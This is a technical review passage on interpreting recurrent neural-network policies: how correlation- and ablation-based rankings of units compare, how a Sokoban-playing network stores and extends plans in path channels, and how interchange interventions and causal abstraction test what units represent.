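Hawes and Nolan chose units by their effects on behaviour, and the groups that predictably shifted the stopping location contained at most ten units, less than 2% of the network. In some tests they zeroed the four units with the highest displacement scores, and in others they scaled the outputs of chosen units up or down. They compared these groups with randomly chosen units, averaging over five random choices. The scaling tests are especially useful because strengthening a signal and weakening it should move the stop in opposite directions, which general damage would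 be unlikely to do.

An earlier conference abstract on the same kind of task, *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory* (Hawes, 2024), reported a similar mismatch for speed. It described a small group of units, important for passing speed information through the network, that interpretability methods from machine learning found but traditional neuroscience methods missed.

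### A ranking based on interventions has an advantage

The displacement score had two advantages over a ranking built from loadings, so its success is weaker evidence against correlation than it may seem. The score comes from ablating one unit, so the group tests partly measure whether the effects of single ablations predict those of group ablations. The score also measures a shift in stopping location, which is one of the outcomes Hawes and Nolan used to judge the groups.

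The prediction could still have failed. Hawes and Nolan calculated the scores in open-loop replay at constant speed, and cut only the recurrent connections. In the group tests, they zeroed each unit's entire output while the agent chose its own actions and moved at varying speeds. For the ranking to work, the effects of single units had to persist despite these changes and not cancel when units were zeroed together.

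The result also doesn't show that single ablations find every important unit. Redundant units would each have a low displacement score, so finding them would take group ablations like those on the quadruped controller.

A fairer comparison would judge the groups by an outcome that none of the rankings used, such as reward at unfamiliar speeds. It would also include a stronger correlational ranking. Location correlation ignores the size of a unit's signal, and a loading includes the size but ignores the unit's outgoing weights. Multiplying each unit's standard deviation by a measure of its outgoing weights would account for both without any ablations, and would rank the units perfectly in the simplified network.

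### What the weaker connectivity modes do

The displacement score also misses the weak connectivity patterns that correct the location estimate when the speed changes. Hawes and Nolan call connectivity patterns "modes", and activity in the two strongest modes contained almost no information about speed. Many weaker modes carried more information about speed and less about location.

With only its five strongest modes, the network still earned more than 75% of rewards at the usual speeds. At half speed, however, it earned no rewards on trials without a cue, even with its 128 strongest modes. The corrections therefore matter most at speeds not used in training.

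To test the role of the weaker modes, Hawes and Nolan deleted connections between modes and ran the agent at half speed without a cue. Reward quickly fell to zero when they deleted the signals from weaker modes to either of the two strongest ones, but stayed above 99% when they deleted the signals that the weaker modes received. They found a similar split in the modes' roles when they trained agents to find reward zones in a two-dimensional maze. With only 64 modes, these agents still collected the rewards, but they took less efficient routes and a decoder recovered their location less accurately.

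At a constant speed, the network has few errors of this kind to correct. A unit that mainly helps with these corrections could therefore have a low displacement score and still matter when the speed varies. Hawes and Nolan also found that the strongest modes connect groups of units with similar displacement scores, which suggests that the score mostly reflects a unit's role in tracking location. Calculating a second score from replays in which the speed changes suddenly would show whether different units rank highest.

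### Activity and contribution in an echo state network

Two years earlier, Fakhar and colleagues had compared activity with causal contribution moment by moment. They used a 36-unit echo state network, a recurrent network with random hidden weights in which training changes only the readout. The network learned to continue a chaotic signal, and its output fed back into the hidden units so that it could keep generating the signal. This task was prediction rather than control, since the network produced no actions.

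Fakhar and colleagues removed many combinations of units and calculated each unit's Shapley value for the output at each time step. The units' contributions at each step add up to the output at that step, and each unit's contributions over time form a curve that can be plotted alongside its activity.

If the network only added its units' signals, the two curves would be identical. Passing the sum through a nonlinear function is enough to make them differ. Suppose the output is tanh(A + B) and A stays at 1. When B is 0, A's contribution is tanh(1), or about 0.76. When B is 3, restoring A first adds 0.76, but restoring it second adds only 0.004, so its average contribution halves to about 0.38, even though its activity has not changed.

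In the trained network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and was close to zero for some units. Units with very similar activity could make very different contributions. One nearly silent unit, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, contributed heavily to the output.

The readout weights explained part of this. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the reverse. The pattern held when Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds. Ranking units by how much their activity fluctuated would therefore have favoured the wrong ones.

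But readout weights cannot explain the correlations near zero. Multiplying a signal by a constant changes its size, and possibly its sign, but the result still has a correlation of 1 or −1 with the original. The rest of the mismatch has to come from the recurrent connections, through which removing a unit also changes what the remaining units do.

Some of that change may have little to do with the unit's normal role. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so removing almost any unit could eventually make the network produce a different stretch of the signal. The calculation would count this difference as part of the unit's contribution. Fakhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a second network, which produced sine waves at a requested frequency, so chaos is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But in that network too, a lesion that only delayed the wave would make the unit's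 contribution look large.

### Where activity did identify causal groups

Recordings have been a much better guide in networks that perform several tasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained 256-unit recurrent networks on 11 short tasks borrowed from neuroscience. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. For each unit, they compared how much its activity varied across trials of the two tasks:

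score = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A score of 1 means the unit varies only in task A, and −1 means it varies only in task B. They zeroed the units at each end of this ranking and calculated a dissociation index, which is high if each ablation harms performance on the matching task but not on the other. They also looked for directions in the hidden state, which are combinations of units, that would separate the tasks better than individual units do.

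| What they ablated | Index with softplus units | Index with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles to one another | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The correlational ranking worked well in softplus networks and failed completely in tanh networks, although both kinds learned every task to more than 95% accuracy. Softplus is a smoothed version of ReLU, so its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, while tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mostly in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Saha and colleagues also searched for a better way to assign whole tanh units to the tasks, but this raised the index only to 0.08.

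Replacing activations with zero may be part of the reason. A softplus unit that hardly varies during a task may stay near zero, in which case zeroing it changes little. A tanh unit that hardly varies may be stuck near 1 or −1, and the rest of the network may depend on that constant signal. Zeroing it would then damage performance on the task, even though its low variance suggested it played no part. Fixing each tanh unit at its average for each task would avoid this damage and show whether the variance ranking works better than the index suggests.

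Ranking by variance also failed to separate tasks that overlap. For pairs of tasks that shared a computation, even the best directions at any angle gave an index of at most 0.052, with either kind of unit. This helps explain why correlation did poorly in Hawes and Nolan's ReLU network. Saha and colleagues looked for units that belong to one task and not another, while Hawes and Nolan looked for the units that matter most within a single computation that nearly all units take part in. Contrasting tasks can identify units specific to one task without identifying which units matter most within a computation.

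Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, also found causal groups of units using variance. They clustered units by the tasks and stages in which their activity varied, then lesioned individual clusters. Lesioning one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, and changed the network's fixed points during the response but not while the stimulus was present. Lesioning a cluster that varied strongly when the network had to respond away from a stimulus hardly changed the dynamics of tasks that required a response towards it.

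The stage of the task was equally important in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, which modelled recordings from animals' prefrontal cortex. Silencing the model's "stimulus" cluster during a stimulus impaired performance. In a navigation policy trained on reward, lesions of "vector" and "transition" units showed that the units that best predicted each type of action score were also causally important. The time cells, however, were no more important than random units.

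In each of these successes, the researchers chose units by a difference between tasks, stages or types of action, and then measured damage to those same tasks, stages or actions. The pattern is weaker in image classifiers. A unit's selectivity for one class barely predicts the overall damage from removing it, but Barrett and colleagues report a significant correlation, with a magnitude of only about 0.22, between selectivity and the accuracy lost on the worst-affected class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class.

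### A direction that predicts well and does nothing

Combining units into a single direction does not guarantee a better result than choosing units one by one. Saha and colleagues trained ten more tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. They used regression to find the directions in the hidden state that best predicted motion, colour and context. These directions explained 77% of the variance in motion, 76% in colour and more than 99.9% in context.

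Removing any one of these directions from the hidden state at every step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The network received the context signal again at every step, so it may not have needed to store it. This explanation fits the motion and colour results less well, because that evidence was noisy and the network had to combine it over time.

The likely explanation is that the network spread the evidence over more directions than regression found. Saha and colleagues trained a decomposition to find 15 directions that were together sufficient for judging motion, and 15 for judging colour. Removing the motion directions lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and affected colour by less than 4%. Removing the colour directions had the reverse effect. Fifteen directions are still a small part of the network's 256-dimensional hidden state, but one was too few. The behaviour-aligned subspace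 of the maze-running policy also contained several directions, and testing any one of them alone might have found nothing.

These directions also combine many units. When Saha and colleagues removed whole units from the same networks, the dissociation index was close to zero for every group size they tried, up to 50 units per variable. Some computations may have no set of important units for a ranking to find.

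### When correlation is a good screen

A screen only has to shortlist most of the important units, because ablation can then sort them. Researchers should therefore judge a screen by how many of those units it shortlists. A rank correlation across the whole network can be misleading, since it depends mostly on the order of the many units that hardly matter. Suppose eight of 512 units have most of the influence and a researcher shortlists the 40 with the highest correlations. A random shortlist of 40 would contain 0.6 of the eight on average. If the researcher's shortlist contains six, the screen has worked very well, even if the most influential unit ranks 30th.

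Keeping only the top-ranked unit is risky, as a comparison in language models shows. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five models copy a domain name or IP address from a prompt. They ranked individual dimensions within the models' attention heads by the damage from zeroing them and, separately, by how much information their activity gave about the type of prompt. The same dimension ranked first by both measures in only one model. In three others, the top dimensions differed but belonged to the same head. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several dimensions carry overlapping versions of the signal, which would make choosing a single dimension partly arbitrary.

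Correlation is most likely to pick the units that interventions pick when the researcher uses a variable close to the action, as Lan and colleagues did with action scores. Location is a poor variable for ranking units in the track task because so much of the network's activity correlates with it. Ranking units by how much their activity differs between two behaviours is more selective, provided that the behaviours don't share most of their computation.

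Units also need to affect the rest of the network with comparable strength. If their outgoing weights differ widely, correlation should be combined with those weights. Work on shrinking image classifiers supports this, since Barrett and colleagues note that the summed size of the weights has been one of the best indicators of a feature's importance. For a policy with a linear readout, the product |wᵢ|σᵢ gives the size of each unit's direct effect on the action. It leaves out effects through memory, so finding stored information requires a measure that covers several time steps.

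Shortlists based on activity do not reliably include constant gates or units whose signals are kept close to zero by feedback. They may include redundant units that single ablations would miss, but researchers then have to test those units in groups. Researchers can estimate how much the shortlist has missed by also testing some randomly chosen units. If ablating the random units does as much damage as ablating the shortlisted ones, the correlations are not helping.

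The usefulness of a correlational screen also depends on how much computation it takes to test every unit directly. At a speed of 1, one pass along a track of length 200 takes about 200 steps, so calculating all 512 displacement scores takes roughly 100,000 simulated steps, few enough that Hawes and Nolan could test every unit. Correlation is more useful when each test needs hundreds of closed-loop rollouts, or when there are too many possible groups of units to test them all.

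## Can important units be turned into an account of how the policy decides?

Ranking a policy's units, even by ablation, doesn't show how they combine to choose an action. That requires examining the weights between them and working out how each hidden state produces the next. In recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can trace much of a decision from the image of the board to the chosen move.

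### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may become unsolvable. Most of the experiments use levels with four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. Memory is useful because it lets the network continue a calculation from one move to the next. The network doesn't need memory to fill in anything hidden, because it sees the whole board at every step.

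Guez and colleagues introduced the network design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The network has three LSTM layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each move. Each pass through the three layers is called a "tick". A layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 maps called channels, and each channel has one hidden unit per square of the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, which gives 9,600 hidden units on a board of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall.

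The layers are convolutional, so most signals reach a unit from the 3-by-3 block of squares around its own, and the same weights apply at every square. The nine weights from one channel to another form a kernel. After the last tick, a readout with 256 units turns the last layer's maps into a move. Training rewards the network for solving levels and putting boxes on targets, with a small penalty for every step. It provides no model of the game and no examples of plans.

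### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters and found behaviour that suggested planning. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels. Without the forced wait, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start. When they replaced these circles with equally long waits, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to have mattered mainly because they gave the network more time to compute.

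To look for a plan in the hidden state, they trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square, and others to predict the agent's direction. The F1 score was 86% for boxes and 72% for the agent. This score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.

They then changed the hidden activity h as little as possible while raising the probe's output to a chosen level α:

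h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

Here p contains the probe's weights. Adding a fixed multiple of p had made the agent act at random. With the adjusted change, the box went in the intended direction 43.7% of the time. The agent did not follow instructions that would obviously have trapped a box, so Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. This raised the rate to 77.8%. For the agent's own direction, the two rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probe predicted that direction fairly well.

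They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will have one clear meaning. Some features matched the next move, but single channels of the original network matched it better in all four directions. For "up", the best feature had an F1 of 84% and the best channel had 92%, as high as a probe trained for the purpose.

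Neither method explained how the network made its decisions. The box probe showed that the network stored and used a plan, but not which weights built it. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once or assigned values for choosing between them, so the probes provided very little evidence of search. They still thought it likely that the network searches, mainly because of how it behaved when given more time, but they couldn't rule out multi-step heuristics. They also found that the decision was almost complete before the readout, with four channels in the last layer already representing the next move. A replacement readout that pooled signals like these, using seven adjustable numbers, matched the original's choice 83% of the time. The altered network also solved 59 of 480 levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions.

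### Changing the planned route

Bush, Chung and colleagues devised the square-by-square probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and used them on a separately trained DRC. The probes assigned each square to one of five classes: up, down, left, right or never. One set predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

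Each probe used only the 32 cell-state values at the square it was predicting, so it had 160 weights. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, but it greatly improved those of a comparison probe that received the board instead of the network's activity. The network evidently stores information about a square's future at that square.

Across the whole board, the probes' predictions formed chains of arrows from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, the chains grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes several grew at once. In some levels, a chain first followed a blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks.

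To test whether the agent follows these chains, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to the cell state at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at one square at the start of the long route, until the agent had acted on it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type.

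| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The direction vector marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network must have worked out the rest. This is better evidence of a plan than forcing a single move would be. But the "never" vectors may have acted much like walls, in which case the network was going around marked squares without comparing the two routes.

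The untrained vectors also succeeded surprisingly often. In the walking tests, their success rates varied widely across the five probes, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of these vectors probably redirected the agent in many levels. The trained vectors' success rates were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points in any test.

### Channels that store future moves

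Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 2024 network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read much of its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and identified 59 "path channels", which store future moves. In a box-right channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Twenty path channels represent box movements, ten represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly show targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

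Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This separation matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the second push moves to the short-term channel.

The labels are approximate. Many maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so a researcher has to realign them first. Taufeeque and colleagues then used a linear model to predict each channel from the current positions and future moves. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the box-movement channels, 0.51 with the agent-movement channels and 0.40 with the unlabelled channels. A linear model can't capture gradual changes or rejected plans, so these figures probably understate how well the labels fit.

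The ablation set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it. This erased what the channel had stored but not what the network could recompute from the current board and the other channels. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 others. Ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%.

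The network evidently keeps most of its plan between steps in the path channels. The other 37 channels could still be important despite the small drop for them, since the network can recompute the targets' positions from the board at any time. Some of those 37 had the strongest effects when Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to change the agent's next move.

| What they edited | Moves changed as intended |
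|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The next-move channels lie just before the readout, so we can learn little about planning from their near-perfect scores. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse than the channels because they gave weight to channels that only correlate with future moves. The results for agent movement support this well, but for box movement the difference is small enough that the uncertainty ranges overlap.

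The scoring rule was also lenient, because an edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative moves. A network that chose at random among four moves would match at least one of three targets 58% of the time. The agent probe's low score suggests that unsuccessful edits usually left the original move unchanged, but equally large edits to arbitrary channels would have been a useful control.

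### How the network builds a plan

The network's first two layers are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine the layers' weights with those leading into a path channel to get a single 9-by-9 kernel. The kernels for box movements start a chain at each end of a possible route by activating squares near a box in the channel's direction and squares near a target in the opposite direction.

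Recurrent kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, then lengthen the chains. Suppose a row has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. In the box-right channel, squares 1 and 5 start active, because a push from square 1 moves the box and a push from square 5 puts it on the target. If each update extends both chains by one square, the first update activates squares 2 and 4, and the second activates square 3, which completes the route. A chain growing only from the box would need four updates to cover the same route.

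The one-square shift in these kernels matches the effect of a push, since a box pushed right from square 2 moves to square 3. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a chain turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so chains tend to run straight until something blocks them.

The encoder and the channels that represent targets add negative values at target and wall squares, which stops the chains from extending past targets or into walls. Negative values can also remove a branch that has already formed, because the extension kernels carry them back along the chain. The output gate in this network ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so it can make a channel negative at a wall.

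In one 20-by-20 level, a chain growing back from the target went straight up, turned at a wall and then hit another. Negative activity spread back from the second wall, the branch faded, and a different turn led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative values near the second wall, the chain continued through it and the network failed to find the correct route.

They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Many losses in the short-term channels probably have another cause, such as competition between directions.

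Even the higher figure may overstate the role of negative activity. Changing a value from −1 to 1 both removes a negative signal and adds a positive one, which could support the plan by itself. Setting the neighbour to zero would separate the two effects.

### How the network chooses between routes

When two routes leave a square in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other, so a small initial advantage is enough to eliminate the weaker option. Suppose each update multiplies a channel's value by 1.2 and subtracts half of the other channel's value. If "down" starts at 1 and "right" at 0.9, they reach 0.75 and 0.58 after one update, and about 0.65 and −0.19 after four.

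Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route's activity soon suppressed the other's. When they zeroed the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the connections cause the suppression in that level, although it doesn't show how often they decide the outcome in ordinary play.

The channel values don't decrease as a route gets longer, even though the training reward penalises every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two chains meet sooner. To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. The agent took the longer route when both plans were two squares from completion, but the shorter route when the longer plan needed three more squares and the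 shorter plan needed two. A ranking of units by importance could not have predicted these choices.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This conclusion is stronger than the one in 2024, which left room for heuristics, and whether it is justified depends partly on what counts as evaluating a plan. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The spread of negative activity from walls is a simple form of evaluation, because it removes routes that can't work. The experiments provide much less evidence that the network compares the rewards that different workable routes would earn.

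### From the plan to a move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also extend their own chains, which take the agent to the box.

Another four channels isolate the direction planned for the agent's current square. The network then spreads the maximum of each of these maps over a further map, so that the chosen direction is active across the whole board. The readout uses the four resulting maps to select the move. After the move, the encoder detects the new positions and adds activity of the opposite sign, which deletes the completed step from the plan.

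This account also helped Taufeeque and colleagues repair a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, chains faded before they met. The original network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15. When the recurrent weights that maintain and extend plans were multiplied by 1.2, it could solve them up to 25 by 25. Scaling all the network's weights worked less well, which suggests the benefit came from strengthening the plan rather than from a general increase in activity. Larger factors could trap the plan in a loop.

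### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only partly reverse-engineered. They leave 21 channels unlabelled and can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which can shorten the total walk. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

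Their description also simplifies the LSTM. Replacing the stored cell state at the start of each step with its average lowered performance by about 21%, so they concentrated on the hidden state and on the gates whose replacement stopped the network from solving any levels. The simplified account therefore leaves out information in the stored cell state that a fair number of solutions depend on.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition between directions. An automatic labelling method found 28 to 36 movement and next-move channels in each. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels had an F1 of only 73.7% when compared with the manual labels. The general design seems to be a common result of training. However, these comparisons cover activity and weights,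 and the causal tests come from the original network, so it is less certain that each part has the same effect in every network.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) studies an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment. Sobotka started from the agent's weights, rather than from units with recognisable meanings, and used differentiable circuit extraction to search for a small subnetwork, or circuit, that could still do a memory task.

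Methods of this kind usually multiply each parameter by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to preserve performance, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then leaves a circuit. Sobotka's smallest circuit kept full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters.

Such a circuit is sufficient for the task, but many others may be too. If a policy holds two redundant copies of a cue, the penalty pushes the search to delete one, and an equally good search could delete the other. Ten such pairs would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small circuits, each with full performance, though the intact policy might use both copies in every pair.

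The search may also improve a circuit instead of just finding it. Sobotka's circuits emerged early in training, and applying their masks to undertrained models improved those models. One interpretation is that the necessary weights were already present but other weights were interfering with them. Deleting parameters can therefore let a network do something it could not do before, so a circuit's performance does not prove that the full network worked the same way.

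Repeating the search from different starting masks would show how much the circuits vary. Deleting only the circuit from the full agent would test whether the agent needs it. Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%. The edits show that these parameters can control behaviour, but other parameters might control it equally well.

### Why Sokoban gave more than a ranked list

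The Sokoban network's spatial layout lets researchers compare a channel directly with the board. Ranking all 9,600 units by importance would probably not have revealed the plan. A unit that represents "push a box right from this square" matters only when a box crosses that square, so its average effect over many levels would be small. The architecture groups that unit in a channel with the 99 units that do the same job for other squares. In the walking robot's LSTM, by contrast, researchers had to run thousands of ablation trials to find groups of important units.

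Shared weights also make the connections easier to interpret. A kernel from one channel to another has nine weights, whereas connecting every unit in one 10-by-10 map to every unit in another would take 10,000 weights, and the rule for extending a plan could then differ from square to square. Once a researcher understands a kernel on one square, the explanation applies everywhere except at the edges of the board.

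Sokoban's rules also make the network easier to interpret. A researcher knows where a pushed box will land and which squares block it, so they can say in advance what a plan should contain and build levels that isolate one choice. The task in Hawes and Nolan's track-running network was also simple and well understood, but this was not enough to make individual units readable, because the location signal was spread over most of them and there was no map to compare them with.

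The same approach may work in other grid-based games. Bush and colleagues found evidence that a DRC playing Mini PacMan plans ahead a varying distance from its current position, instead of building routes from both ends. They also found preliminary signs of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Both networks have the spatial layout and shared weights that made the first network easier to interpret, so these results don't show how well the approach would work on a robot controller that lacks those features.

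## What can interventions on units fail to establish?

Ablation can support the claim that a unit affects behaviour, but not that the unit carries a named variable or that the policy uses this variable in the way an explanation describes. Researchers often go on to infer the other two from the same result. For example, after finding that a robot stops early without unit 7, they might conclude that unit 7 counts the remaining steps, and then that the robot decides when to stop by counting down.

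The displacement score of Hawes and Nolan, for example, can be the same for units that do different jobs. In the simplified track network, silencing a unit that supplied 10% of the location estimate moved the stop from 100 to about 111. Silencing a unit that supplied 10% of the speed signal that the agent adds up would move the stop just as far, because the estimate would grow 10% too slowly. So would silencing a unit that normally lowers the stopping threshold from 111 to 100.

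Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three criteria for when part of a system represents a property: the part has information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The last criterion suggests a test that needs no intervention. If a robot sometimes stops a step early by mistake, a unit that counts the remaining steps should have a count that is one too low just before the robot stops.

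### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention copies a unit's value from one run into another to test what the unit carries. Suppose a robot receives a direction and a number of steps at the start, then has to walk that far and stop without further signals. A researcher suspects that unit 7 stores the number of steps remaining.

1. In the source run, the robot has to walk eight steps east. The researcher pauses it after three steps, when five remain, and records unit 7.
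2. In the target run, the robot has to walk five steps west. The researcher pauses it after one step, when four remain.
3. The researcher replaces unit 7's value in the target run with the recorded value and leaves every other unit alone.
4. The hypothesis predicts that the robot will now walk five more steps west, so it will stop after six steps instead of five.
5. The researcher resumes the target run and counts the steps.

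The direction of the added step matters because copying the whole hidden state would also add a step, but to the east. The table shows the total number of steps west the robot would take if unit 7 stored something else, assuming the run ends when the robot stops.

| What unit 7 stores | Zeroed once | Value copied once |
|---|---|---|
| Steps remaining | 1 | 6 |
| Whether to keep walking | 1 | 5 |
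| Steps taken so far | 6 | 3 |

Zeroing unit 7 can't show whether it is a counter or a simple switch. Copying its value from another run can, because a switch would have the same value in both runs, so copying it would change nothing. The researcher should also copy from several source runs that have five steps remaining but different starting instructions. If unit 7 carries only the number of steps remaining, the copied values should all have the same effect.

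In a recurrent policy, the result also depends on how long the copying continues. If the researcher copies the value once, the policy has to count down from it without further intervention. If they hold the unit at the copied value, the count never reaches zero and the robot never stops. They could instead copy the source run's current value at every step (5, 4, 3 and so on), in which case the robot should again take six steps in total.

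Comparing a single copy with copying at every step can show whether the unit stores the count or only passes it on. Suppose other units keep the count and rewrite unit 7 at every step. They would overwrite a single copied value before it affected when the robot stops, so the robot would still take five steps. Copying at every step would make it take six. A change in the number of steps after a single copy is therefore better evidence of storage. Copying at every step is also harder to interpret in closed loop, because the source values come from a run with different observations.

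If a swap doesn't change behavior as expected, the unit may still carry the variable, because redundant units may outweigh its effect or feedback may correct the change. Like an ablation, a swap can create a combination of values that doesn't normally occur.

### When does an algorithm describe a network?

Researchers already know every low-level causal fact about an artificial network, since they have its weights and equations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simpler algorithm is a faithful description of those facts. Their theory requires a map τ that translates network states into the algorithm's variables, and a matching rule ω that translates interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

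τ(result of running the network after intervention i) = result of running the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention that the rule covers. In the robot example, changing unit 7 and letting the policy run has to give the same outcome as changing "steps remaining" in the algorithm and letting the algorithm run. For a recurrent network, the researcher can treat each variable at each time step as a separate variable, so that causes always come before their effects. In closed loop, the algorithm also has to include the way actions change later observations.

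Real networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network behaves as the algorithm predicts.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this test to GRUs and LSTMs that learned to count. Each network received 1 to 20 tokens and then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. The proposed algorithm has a "count" that rises before the trigger and falls after it, and a "phase" that records whether the trigger has appeared.

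In a 20-unit LSTM, the activity of two units closely followed the count. But when Grant and colleagues copied their activity from one sequence into another, the network behaved as predicted in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

They had much more success with directions that combine units. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation Q of the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

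h′ = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Qh_target + DQh_source]

D selects the coordinates to copy. For LSTMs, the search covers the cell state and hidden state together. Gradient descent adjusts Q so that the network's behaviour after the swaps matches the algorithm's, and accuracy is measured on a separate set of swaps. With a more general linear map in place of the rotation, copying a single direction transferred the count in the 20-unit LSTM with 82.6% accuracy.

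Swaps made with a general linear map can fail to establish which algorithm a network uses. In one version of the task, the same token appeared before and after the trigger. For GRUs trained on this version, rotations gave fairly low accuracy, but general linear maps gave over 95% both for the algorithm with one count and for a different algorithm that keeps separate counts of the tokens seen and the tokens produced. The swaps could not distinguish between these two algorithms because a linear map can turn the two counts into one by subtraction. The test could still distinguish some algorithms, since a third reached only 89.4% on these networks.

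### The non-linear representation dilemma

If a general linear map can fit two algorithms, a more flexible map might fit almost any. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings and digital images are.
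- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps in which every copied value comes from a real input. If each input leaves a unique hidden state, a flexible map can identify the input from that state and look up the value the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into a hidden state that produces the required output. The map then contains much of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

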